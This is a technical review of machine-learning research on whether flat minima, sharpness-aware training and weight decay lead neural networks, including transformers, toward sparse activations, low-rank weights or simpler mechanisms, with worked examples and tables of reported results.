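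The ordinary trace is also less informative under logistic loss, because a network can flatten the landscape by becoming more confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) constructs single-input networks that fit all the labels and are arbitrarily flat, yet have one active neuron for every training example. By contrast, when single-input two-layer ReLU networks train on noisy targets with squared loss, every interpolating solution is sharp.

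The formula for active neurons comes from the gradient with respect to a block's input weights. Let x be the block's input for one token and aⱼ the activation of neuron j. The gradient for neuron j's input weights is (∂ℓ/∂aⱼ)x if the neuron is active and zero if it is silent. Its squared length, summed over neurons, is therefore

‖x‖² Σ (∂ℓ/∂aⱼ)², with the sum over active neurons only

A sum is the number of terms times their average. Averaging over examples and rearranging gives

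mean number of active neurons = F / G

where F is the augmented flatness for the block's input weights, and G is the mean of ‖x‖²(∂ℓ/∂aⱼ)² over all cases in which a neuron is active. Transformers usually apply LayerNorm before an MLP block, an operation that rescales each token's vector to a standard length. If LayerNorm's own adjustable parameters are off, ‖x‖² is simply the number of entries in x.

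This identity holds for almost any setting of the weights, including the random one before training, so it can't show by itself that flat minima are sparse. A low F goes with few active neurons only if G doesn't fall as well. For example, when a neuron splits into a hundred weak copies, F stays the same, G falls to a hundredth, and the number of active neurons rises a hundredfold.

Having more than one token complicates this further, because all tokens share the same weights, so their gradients add up and may cancel. If one token contributes a gradient of +1 to a weight and another contributes −1, the total gradient is zero even though both tokens activated the neuron. Peng and colleagues avoid this by imagining a network that has a separate copy of the MLP weights for each token. The copied network computes the same outputs, but the squared gradients add up to 2 instead of cancelling. The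 formula then holds with F measured in the copied network, where it describes robustness to independent noise in each token's copy of the weights. This differs from flatness in the real network, where changing a weight affects all tokens together. For example, if both tokens contribute a gradient of +1, the squared gradient is 4 in the real network and 2 in the copied one.

Strictly, the formula counts neurons whose output responds to a small change in their input. With ReLU these are the active neurons, but with other activation functions they need not be. Peng and colleagues trained vision transformers with artificial activation functions that have a flat stretch at a non-zero value. In most deep MLP blocks, at least 70% of the neurons ended up on the flat stretch, where they were active but didn't respond to small changes. The saturated sigmoid units in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's networks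 are similar. Training in these experiments seems to favour neurons that don't respond to small changes, which with ReLU are the inactive ones.

### The networks became sparser without becoming flatter

Peng and colleagues measured F and G while training ViT-Base, a vision transformer with ReLU neurons, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. F rose, most of all early in training, so by this measure the networks became sharper. F would have fallen if flatness drove sparsity in the simplest way. The number of active neurons still fell, because G rose faster than F. For example, if F triples while G grows tenfold, 30% of the originally active neurons remain active.

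Later in the ImageNet run, sparsity got worse again. Peng and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm's scale factors shrank, which made the inputs to the MLP blocks smaller and slowed the growth of G. If weight decay also applied to these factors, it could contribute to their shrinkage and so make the network less sparse.

The conjectured explanation for why F and G behave as they do is that training moves toward flatter minima and has already reduced G as far as it can, so the only way left to lower F is to silence neurons. This explanation is unproven and hard to reconcile with the measurements, in which G rises.

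*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a more directly causal argument. It starts from the idea that a flat network must tolerate small disturbances to its weights and hidden features. Peng, Qi and colleagues prove a chain of upper bounds that makes sparsity one possible source of this tolerance, and then try to rule out the others. The weight matrices could shrink, but they cite earlier evidence that weights grow during training. The gradients could also point in directions that the matrices barely transmit. Against this, they report that most of the relevant non-zero eigenvalues in a vision transformer and a language model differ by a factor of at most 100.

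That argument assumes a pressure towards flatness, and for transformers it also assumes that noise is added to the weights during training. A factor of 100 also allows considerable use of the second escape route. The argument makes it plausible that flatness contributes to sparsity, but it doesn't establish how much.

### Three changes that make transformers sparser

The formula suggests lowering F or raising G, and Peng and colleagues changed the transformer in three ways to do so:

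- They kept LayerNorm's scale factors from falling below 1, so that the inputs to the MLP blocks stay large and G stays high.
- They added a separate trainable bias to each token just before each MLP block. Random variation in the gradients then disturbs each token differently, which should push training towards flatter regions and lower F.
- They replaced ReLU with an activation function called JSReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and x + x²/2 for positive ones. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and then keeps rising, so reducing a neuron's input also reduces its slope until the neuron switches off.

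The table gives the percentage of neurons active before and after the changes. The training figures are averages over the whole of training, and the test figures come from the final evaluation.

| Model and data | Training | Test | Relative fall (training, test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 10.4 → 4.6 | 8.7 → 5.5 | 56%, 37% |
| T5-Base, web text (C4) | 30.2 → 15.3 | 29.9 → 18.0 | 49%, 40% |
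| ViT-Large, scenes (Places365) | 4.9 → 2.0 | 3.9 → 1.8 | 59%, 54% |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet | 5.6 → 4.0 | 5.7 → 4.1 | 29%, 28% |
| ViT-Base, captioned images (LAION) | 9.0 → 7.3 | 9.2 → 7.5 | 19%, 18% |

Peng and colleagues summarise the results as improvements of at least 36% at inference and at least 50% in training. Those figures hold for ViT-Base on ImageNet and, to within a percentage point, for the language model T5. The gains were smaller for Swin, another vision transformer, and on the captioned images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.35% to 76.77% for ViT-Base and barely changed for Swin, while T5's test loss improved slightly. Each model had only one pretraining run.

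The changes also reduced the share of active neurons when Peng and colleagues added them to an already trained T5. After a short further round of training, 19.9% of its neurons were active on test data, compared with 30.4% after the same round without the changes. In an already trained ViT-Base, however, the share of active neurons rose to 10.2% after the extra training, and accuracy fell by about three points.

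These savings in computation are useful, but they are weak evidence that flatness causes sparsity. Only one of the changes, the token biases, was meant to make the network flatter. In ViT-Base, keeping LayerNorm's scale factors from getting too small raised G while F stayed about the same, and Peng and colleagues credit much of the gain to this restriction. In a trial run without it, sparsity in training improved much less, although some other settings also differed. In T5 the restriction made little difference, so the gain came from the biases and JSReLU together, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

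### Flat minima and compressed representations

Flatness also limits how strongly a network's output can react to its input. A small change to x alters the first layer's result, Wx, and a suitable small change to the weights W would alter it in exactly the same way. A network that tolerates small changes to W must therefore tolerate small changes to x. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound:

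sensitivity ≤ ‖W‖ · √(mean of 1/‖x‖²) · √(trace of H)

The sensitivity is the average, over the training examples, of the largest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The bound requires squared loss and a nearly exact fit to the training data. Similar bounds hold for the factor by which the network shrinks a small volume around each input, and for the sensitivity of the output to every hidden layer.

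Because the bound includes the factor ‖W‖, a flatter network can still be more sensitive if its weights are larger. Weight decay can also tighten the bound by shrinking W, even if the trace stays the same.

The bound held up as a rough guide in experiments. While VGG-11, an image classifier, was training on CIFAR-10, sensitivity and the trace fell together once the network nearly fitted its data. But in one setting the volumes kept shrinking after the trace had levelled off, so something besides flatness also affected them. Chen and colleagues also trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of architecture and dataset. In some combinations, the first-layer sensitivity was negatively correlated with its bound because of the factor ‖W‖, but the version that covers all layers was positively correlated with its bound in every combination.

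Chen and colleagues also compared 181 pretrained vision transformers and related models. These models had been trained with a cross-entropy loss, so the researchers measured sharpness by applying a squared loss to the finished networks. Flatter models tended to be less sensitive, but only after sharpness and sensitivity were both adjusted for scale, and two model families were clear outliers.

Chen and colleagues call low sensitivity "compression", but it isn't sparsity in any of the senses that matter for circuits. A network that outputs 0.01x is very insensitive, whether it uses one neuron or a thousand. Their closest measure to low rank is local dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the output moves when the input changes slightly. Flatness doesn't bound local dimensionality, because this number stays the same if all the movements shrink by the same factor. In VGG-11,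 local dimensionality fell as the loss approached zero, then varied in ways that the trace did not explain.

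## When does flatness fail to indicate simplicity?

A flat network may do badly on new examples or use a complicated mechanism, and neither failure implies the other. For example, a network that outputs zero for every input is as simple as possible but useless, and a lookup table that covers every possible input makes no errors but contains no rule. Most published counterexamples to flatness concern performance on new examples, and only some of them are relevant to simplicity.

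### Rescaling the weights

When the model f = uv, a product of two weights, exactly fits a target of 1, the Hessian of half the squared error has trace u² + v². The trace is 2 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both pairs compute the same function.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) generalized this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They proved that, at any minimum of a ReLU network where the Hessian is non-zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a suitable α and dividing the next layer's by α can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large without changing any output. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead doesn't help, because it is infinite around every minimum where neither layer is zero. In the example, the settings with uv between 0.9 and 1.1 include a strip between two hyperbolas. The strip gets thinner but never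 ends, and its area is infinite.

Rescaling can make the fit arbitrarily sharp, but it can't bring the trace below 2, because u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|. So the objection shows that a sharp minimum need not be complex, but the flattest minima might still be simple. Weight decay also weakens the objection, because the squared norm is also u² + v², so decay pulls the weights towards (1, 1).

More broadly, Dinh and colleagues point out that changing the parameterisation can make a minimum either flatter or sharper. For example, the common technique of weight normalisation writes a weight vector as a length times v/‖v‖. Only the direction of v matters, so doubling v leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Rescaling v can therefore make any minimum arbitrarily flat or sharp in v without changing the function. A comparison of flatness means little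 without a stated parameterisation.

### Measures that allow for rescaling

One reply is to balance the layers before comparing them, which gives the example a trace of 2 whatever its original scale. This is enough for a single product, but matrices can be rescaled in more ways. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of flatness and proposes a new one. One parameter setting is flatter than another if, within every sufficiently small radius, the largest change in the loss around it is smaller. This definition works for ReLU networks at points where the Hessian doesn't exist. It can also be used to distinguish minima that have the same largest Hessian eigenvalue. For the function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, that eigenvalue is the same at every minimum (x₁, 0), but only (0, 0) is flat in Josz's sense.

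The maximum stretch of a matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. For two matrices whose product XY must equal M, Josz proved that a solution is flat exactly when X and Y each have a maximum stretch equal to the square root of M's. Suppose M keeps the first of two coordinates and deletes the second. Its maximum stretch is 1, so X and Y must each have a maximum stretch of 1. The solution X = Y = M is flat, and both factors have rank 1. But the solution where X is the identity matrix and Y = M is equally flat, although X now has rank 2 and its second direction has no effect on the product. This worst-case flatness doesn't remove the unused direction, but weight decay would, because the squared norms of X and Y add up to 2 in the first solution and 3 in the second. A preference for a low trace would also remove it.

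Another reply is to multiply each curvature by the square of the corresponding weight. In the example, this gives u²v² = 1 for each weight, at any scale. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) uses two similar measures: relative flatness, which corrects the curvature of one layer for the size of its weights, and the Fisher–Rao norm, which multiplies the gradient of the loss by the weights.

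The Fisher–Rao norm is unaffected by rescaling the weights in ways that preserve the function, but it also doesn't reflect other differences between networks, such as how many neurons they use. In a plain ReLU network with K weight matrices and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies the output by c to the power K, so the inner product of the weights and the output's gradient with respect to them is K times the output. The norm therefore depends only on K, the outputs and the labels. Two networks of the same depth that compute the same function have the same norm, even if one uses four neurons and the other a hundred.

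A more thorough approach treats all parameter settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measures curvature in the space of these points. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that, at an exact fit, the trace in this space is still the average squared length of the output's gradient. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that transformers have symmetries beyond rescaling, so the approach has to cover those too.

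The result depends on how one measures distance between the points. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives a natural distance from how much the outputs on the training sample change. But under this distance, with squared loss and an exact fit, the loss rises equally fast in every direction, so the trace only counts directions. The local learning coefficient, another measure that doesn't depend on how the weights are written, is closer to such a count. The paper's construction also excludes any weight setting that a symmetry leaves unchanged, such as one where a neuron's weights are all zero, since rescaling zero gives zero. Networks with switched-off neurons, which are the ones that matter for sparsity, therefore fall outside the definition unless one deletes those neurons first.

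### Equally flat networks with four neurons and a hundred

Even without rescaling, small details of the architecture can determine whether the flattest networks are simple. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained the networks on 100 examples with squared loss, using SAM with one example per step. Sharpness here means the trace of the Hessian.

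| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes, with enough data | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the data | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

When neurons have biases, a network that memorizes its training data can be as flat as one that generalizes. The memorizing network is a lookup table with one neuron for each training example. The inputs are corners of a 30-dimensional cube, and a bias lets each neuron cut off a single corner, so the network outputs zero on every input outside the training set. The same construction works at any depth, and for any training set in which no point lies in the convex hull of the others. The generalizing network has four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs, and is correct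 on every possible input.

Both networks have exactly one active neuron on each training example. With suitably scaled weights, that neuron adds 2√31 (about 11.1) to the trace for half the squared error, the lowest value any fit can reach. Here, flatness is consistent with few active neurons per example, but it does not reflect the total number of neurons or whether they implement a rule.

The parameter norm does distinguish the rule from the table. If each neuron has its smallest possible norm and biases are excluded, the squared weights sum to about 11 for the rule. They sum to about 548 for a table of 100 neurons that outputs zero on all other corners of the cube, because cutting off one corner requires large weights. The experiments are consistent with this. SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance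 began to deteriorate after 4,000 passes through the data.

Without biases, the boundary where a neuron switches on has to pass through the origin, so the neuron can't cut off a single corner of the cube. Wen and colleagues proved that all the flattest networks without biases generalise once the number of examples is somewhat larger than the number of inputs.

Batch normalisation rules out the table in another way. The simplified version divides each neuron's output by its root mean square over the training set and multiplies it by a trainable factor γ. Let v be the neuron's output weight. If the neuron is active on a share q of the examples, always at the same strength, γv must equal √q for it to contribute 1 to the output. The rule needs four neurons at ½ each, a total of 2, while the table needs a hundred at 0.1 each, a total of 10. The proof relies on this total, the sum of |γv|, so with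 batch normalisation, low trace acts like a lasso across neurons.

The theorem assumes that every pattern of the other 28 inputs occurs with all four sign combinations of the two relevant inputs, and that these patterns vary in every direction. The experiment's training set was not required to meet this condition, yet SAM still found a readable solution. The four largest neurons had weights of about 13 to 19 on each of the two relevant inputs, while their weights on the other 28 had a combined length of at most 0.03. Flatness accompanied a sparse mechanism here only because normalisation changed what flatness penalises.

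Layer normalisation divides each activation by the length of the vector of all activations on that example. When only one neuron is active, the result is always 1, so the table and the rule are again equally flat. SAM still generalised almost perfectly, even when Wen and colleagues fixed the norm of the first layer. They attribute this to an unknown mechanism. So when SAM finds a simple network, flatness isn't necessarily the reason.

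### More accurate networks in sharper regions

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared training methods on image classifiers. For each of ten random seeds, every method started from the same weights and used the data in the same order. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with training accuracy calculated from the reported gap between training and test accuracy. Augmentation means randomly rotating and cropping the images. Lower values of both measures count as flatter.

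| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were usually the least accurate, but on the TinyImageNet dataset, SAM alone improved accuracy while lowering the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427. More sharpness was not always better, either. When the researchers increased SAM's radius on CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at 83.5% with a norm of 8.7, then fell to 62.9% with a norm of 14.8.

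Part of the pattern may reflect how confident the networks are rather than what function they learned. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) shows that under cross-entropy, solutions with low loss and large weights tend to have a small Hessian. The baseline networks had a training loss of about 0.0001, so they had almost no gradient or curvature. The augmented networks fitted their training images less completely, and this alone would raise both measures.

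Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of a more complex function. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points, using 100 seeds, and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified every point correctly, but sharpness rose by both measures as the gap narrowed. They also trained ResNet-18 on randomised labels, which raised the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.031 to 283. This is weaker evidence because they measured all the networks on the original labels, and a network that has learned random labels isn't at a minimum of that loss.

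If their interpretation is right, flatness still indicates simplicity, but a simple function doesn't always generalise well. They did not formally define a function's complexity, count neurons or trace circuits, so we can't tell from their results whether the sharper networks had larger mechanisms.

### How more data changes the landscape

More training data also produces sharper networks that generalise better. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and compared them on the loss surface of a small subset that all of them fit. They shifted each network's weights in 500 random directions until the loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. They used the distances r to estimate the volume of the surrounding basin, which is proportional to the average of rⁿ for a network with n weights.

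Because the estimate raises each distance to the power of the number of weights, the longest distance dominates the result. In a network with 10,000 weights, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10⁴³. The estimate also counts only points connected to the centre by a straight line that stays inside the basin. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) replaces plain volume with the probability that a random draw of weights, for example from a Gaussian distribution, lands in the region. This probability is always finite, but a Gaussian makes large weights unlikely, so the measure depends on parameter norm as well as flatness.

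Networks trained on 60 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had the largest basins on the loss surface for those 60 images. Their test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on all 60,000. The ranking of basin sizes stayed the same when Fan and colleagues measured basins by the average or shortest distance instead of the longest. When they measured each network on its own training data, the longest distance fell to roughly 28% of its original value as the data grew a thousandfold.

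Most sharp minima still generalize poorly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) found much smaller basins when networks were trained on correct examples mixed with mislabelled ones. Fan and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where as little as 3% extra mislabelled data made a visible difference. They also found that SAM led to larger basins and modestly better accuracy than AdamW. So flatness can be useful for comparing networks trained on the same data, but misleading when the amount of data differs.

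The description-length argument predicts the MNIST result. A network that recognises 60,000 digits needs more precise weights than one that recognises 60, so it takes more bits to describe. The larger basin does belong to the simpler network, but that network doesn't classify digits well.

Fan and colleagues' experiment on arithmetic modulo 97 is more directly relevant to simplicity. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the basin shrank steadily. They describe the final networks as "not flat, but still simple", but they base the claim of simplicity on earlier studies of such networks and did not measure it themselves. Basin volumes also varied about as much between random seeds as between amounts of data. In contrast to their result, work based on relative flatness links grokking to flatter solutions.

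### Solutions reached by easy early steps

Flatness describes the loss landscape around a trained network, not the path training took to get there. In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, Vaintrob and Panickssery (2023) argue that the path matters because gradient descent is greedy, taking whatever step lowers the loss now. They imagine an algorithm made of two circuits, each of which needs 10 correct parameters and lowers the loss by itself. A rival algorithm needs only 15 correct parameters but doesn't lower the loss until all of them are set.

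Suppose a task can be solved either by two 10-parameter circuits, found one after the other, or by a 15-parameter solution that must be found all at once. If each parameter had two candidate values, finding the two circuits would take at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 guesses, while finding the 15-parameter solution would take up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Training would tend to find the two circuits, even though the 15-parameter solution is simpler and probably lies in a wider region because it constrains fewer parameters. On this view, trained networks should look like collections of shallow circuits rather than the most elegant algorithm for the task.

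Vaintrob and Panickssery tested a related prediction on images that combined a handwritten digit with a small pattern. Either feature was enough to determine the image's label. The network learned a separate circuit for each, at comparable rates.

The second circuit still lowers the loss, however. Suppose each circuit identifies the label with certainty on 90% of images and assigns equal probability to ten labels on the rest, and that the two fail independently. One circuit alone has a cross-entropy loss of 0.1 × ln 10, about 0.23, while the two together have about 0.023, because both fail on only 1% of images. Accordingly, the researchers found that the loss rose steeply towards a network with only one of the circuits, with a curvature comparable to the ten or so largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. The single-circuit networks lay along sloping valleys that led down to the network with both.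 Minimizing the loss would therefore favour learning both circuits even if the training method weren't greedy.

They also trained a network on modular addition and watched a circuit form for each frequency. The circuits appeared in sequence, but often two or three formed at nearly the same time, which would be unlikely if training discovered each one greedily and independently. Neither experiment included a shorter algorithm that the network could only learn all at once, so the central prediction, that training would fail to learn such an algorithm, remains untested.

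## Does stronger weight decay make trained networks sparser or lower in rank?

Stronger weight decay lowers the rank of some weight matrices, most clearly in the attention layers of transformers. The evidence that it leaves fewer non-zero weights is much weaker, because the usual way of counting them treats small weights as zero.

### Why attention layers should lose rank

In each attention head, the network multiplies two pairs of matrices. The query-key product, W_KᵀW_Q, determines how strongly one token attends to another. The value-projection product, PW_V, determines what information moves between them. A matrix scales a set of perpendicular input directions by factors called singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

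Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, applied a known inequality to these products. For any two matrices A and B,

sum of the singular values of ABᵀ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, which is the matrix version of two factors having the same size. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that this condition holds wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, for any differentiable loss. They also proved that the gap between the two sides closes exponentially fast under gradient descent with very small steps, provided the weights stay bounded. The squared penalty therefore acts like a lasso on the singular values long before training has converged.

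Their worked example is a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Suppose the best fit without a penalty has singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A penalty of strength 0.4 on the two weight matrices subtracts 0.4 from each singular value of their product, stopping at zero. This leaves 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the rank falls from five to three. If the network has a single weight matrix instead, the same penalty divides every singular value by 1.4 and the rank stays at five.

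The theory is less clear for AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW stops at the same points as gradient descent on a loss with a penalty of a different strength. But Jacobs and colleagues analyse sign descent on products of single weights, and derive a penalty whose pull weakens near zero when the product has only two factors.

### Rank in trained language models

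Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and varied the decay in the attention layers separately from the rest. They measured each matrix's "pseudo-rank", the fraction of its singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their total. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change this measure. The pseudo-rank fell as decay rose, and a decay of 0.1 was enough to reduce it noticeably compared with no decay. They found the same in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

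Weight decay in the attention layers had little effect on performance. With decay fixed at 0.1 in the MLP blocks, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 11.72 with no attention decay, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. Decay in the MLP blocks had a larger effect. With attention decay fixed at 0.1, raising MLP decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

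Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal in its attention heads. This is consistent with the theory but is not evidence of low rank, because balanced factors can have full rank.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the measurement on larger models. They trained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion, all with AdamW. Their most fine-grained comparison used eleven OLMo-2 models, each trained on 30 billion tokens, with weight decay values from 0 to 1.0. In the two layers they plotted, the pseudo-rank of both products fell steadily as weight decay increased.

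At the usual weight decay of 0.1, however, both products were nearly full rank, unlike in the smaller models of Kobayashi and colleagues. Full rank here means 128, the width of a head in these OLMo-2 models, because the rank of a head's product can't exceed that width even though tokens have 2,048 dimensions. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the value-projection product kept its rank up to a decay of 1.0, beyond which both its rank and the models' performance collapsed. The inequality applies equally to both products, so it doesn't explain why the query-key product is so much more sensitive to weight decay.

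Weight decay of 0.1 may have a weak effect because the training runs are too short. With the learning rates and batch sizes Han and colleagues used, an OLMo-2 run takes about 14,300 steps. Over that many steps, a decay of 0.1 alone would shrink an unused weight to about 73% of its starting value, whereas a decay of 1.0 would shrink it to about 4%. But the released OLMo-2 model of the same size, which trained for far longer, is also nearly full rank. The learning-rate schedule may matter more. Han and colleagues found lower rank at 0.1 in models they trained on 210 billion tokens, and they suspect the cause is a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for much of the run.

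Lower rank did not necessarily make the models worse. Among the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, validation loss was lowest at a decay of 0.6. In the longer runs, validation loss rose from 2.609 at a decay of 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, but the model with a decay of 0.3 did best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that lower rank might make a model easier to adapt, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, because decay also changes other properties of the model.

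### Moderate and excessive decay

The effect on rank extends beyond attention. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describes experiments from 2024 on an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. The classifier was trained using SGD with weight decay values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the others using AdamW with 0, 0.1, 1 and 10.

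Yunis measured the effective rank of individual weight matrices instead of products. This meant dividing a matrix's singular values by their sum, so that they form a probability distribution, and taking the entropy. The entropy is high when the singular values are similar and low when a few dominate. Yunis then divided it by the ordinary rank to compare matrices of different sizes.

Effective rank fell during training in most matrices of all four networks, and it fell faster with stronger decay. Too much decay made the whole matrix collapse towards zero, and the strength at which this happened depended on the network and task. Moderate decay could improve performance over no decay, and some networks with very low rank still generalised, but performance dropped sharply when the rank became too low. Effective rank ignores the overall size of the matrix, so it can't distinguish a useful reduction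 in rank from a collapse of the whole matrix. A comparison also needs the norm and the loss.

Yunis also tested whether the networks needed their small singular values by deleting the smaller half of the singular values in every matrix except the last. All four networks performed about as well as before. This test used ordinary training settings, though, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. Low rank can also arise without weight decay. In networks trained without it, Yunis found that the middle layers had lower effective rank when the labels were correct than when they were random.

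### A form of decay that targets singular values

An ordinary decay step multiplies every singular value of a matrix by the same factor, so it doesn't change the effective rank. Under ordinary decay, rank can fall only because the gradient restores some directions and not others. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) introduces a step that instead subtracts the same amount from every singular value. If a matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.01, an ordinary step of 0.5% leaves 0.995 and 0.00995, while a spectral step of 0.005 leaves 0.995 and 0.005. Unlike the exact lasso step, which stops at zero, the spectral step can push a very small singular value past zero, so it concentrates the spectrum without producing exact zeros.

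Andriianov and colleagues tested this on LLaMA language models with 124 to 500 million parameters. They define effective rank as the exponential of the entropy, so it equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In a 257-million-parameter model trained with Adam, spectral decay of strength 0.7 reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10%, compared with no decay.

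They compared spectral decay with ordinary decay by compressing the finished models. A matrix of low rank can be replaced by two thin matrices with fewer entries in total, with some loss of accuracy. When they allowed validation loss to rise by 4%, they could compress the 500-million-parameter model by a factor of 1.89 after spectral decay but only 1.14 after ordinary decay. Ordinary decay evidently left few directions that the network could do without, which fits the nearly full-rank attention products that Han and colleagues found at a weight decay of 0.1.

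In one spectrally decayed model, reducing each matrix to its effective rank preserved performance, while reducing it further degraded performance sharply, so the reduced effective rank was close to the rank the model needed. Spectral decay also limited memorisation more than ordinary decay did. On 3,000 handwritten digits with 60% of the labels replaced at random, a ReLU network reached a test accuracy of 45.7% with no decay, 45.8% with ordinary decay and 63.6% with spectral decay.

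How much the loss rises as rank falls depends on the optimiser and on when the decay starts. With Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, large reductions in rank came with a steep rise in loss. Muon also gave higher effective ranks than Adam under the same ordinary decay, so the decay coefficient alone doesn't determine the rank. Training a finished model for 1,000 more steps with spectral decay reduced its effective rank by 15.9% and raised its validation loss by 2.46%.

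### Counting weights near zero

For individual weights, the most direct measurements come from Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. They trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, using AdamW, and counted the share of weights whose absolute value was below 0.1, 0.01 or 0.0001. The share rose with decay at all three thresholds. Performance improved up to the usual setting and then deteriorated:

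| Weight decay | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 |
| 3.0 | 773.42 |

At a decay of 3.0, most weights were below 0.01, but the model was useless.

A fixed threshold can't distinguish a network with many unused weights from one whose weights have all shrunk. Muhtar and colleagues drew their starting weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. About 38% of such weights are below 0.01 in magnitude before training begins, and nearly all are below 0.1. The next table gives the shares for weights drawn from bell curves of three widths. The last column uses a threshold of one-tenth of the weights' root mean square, which is their typical size.

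| Standard deviation | Below 0.01 | Below 0.0001 | Below a tenth of typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 38% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 68% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 0.002 | nearly 100% | 4% | 8% |

The three sets of weights differ only by a constant factor, yet the fixed thresholds make the smallest set look far sparser.

Weight decay causes this kind of shrinkage. In a simplified model, Muhtar and colleagues derived a bound on the variance of the weights that eventually falls in inverse proportion to the decay. If the variance behaves the same way, ten times as much decay makes the weights about 3.2 times smaller. If the weights start out normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the share with magnitude below 0.01 then rises from 38% to 89%, even though the distribution keeps its shape. Uniform shrinkage could therefore account for much of the measured rise, so the counts are not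 good evidence that decay removes connections.

### What would count as sparsity

A first correction is to divide each weight by the typical size of the weights in its matrix before counting the small ones. Decay would then make a matrix sparser only if the share of relatively small weights were higher than in a matching network trained without decay. This correction isn't enough when neurons in the same layer have different scales, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights w by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weight v by the same constant doesn't change the neuron's contribution. A better measure of a neuron's size is the product ‖w‖|v|, relative to the same product for the other neurons in the layer.

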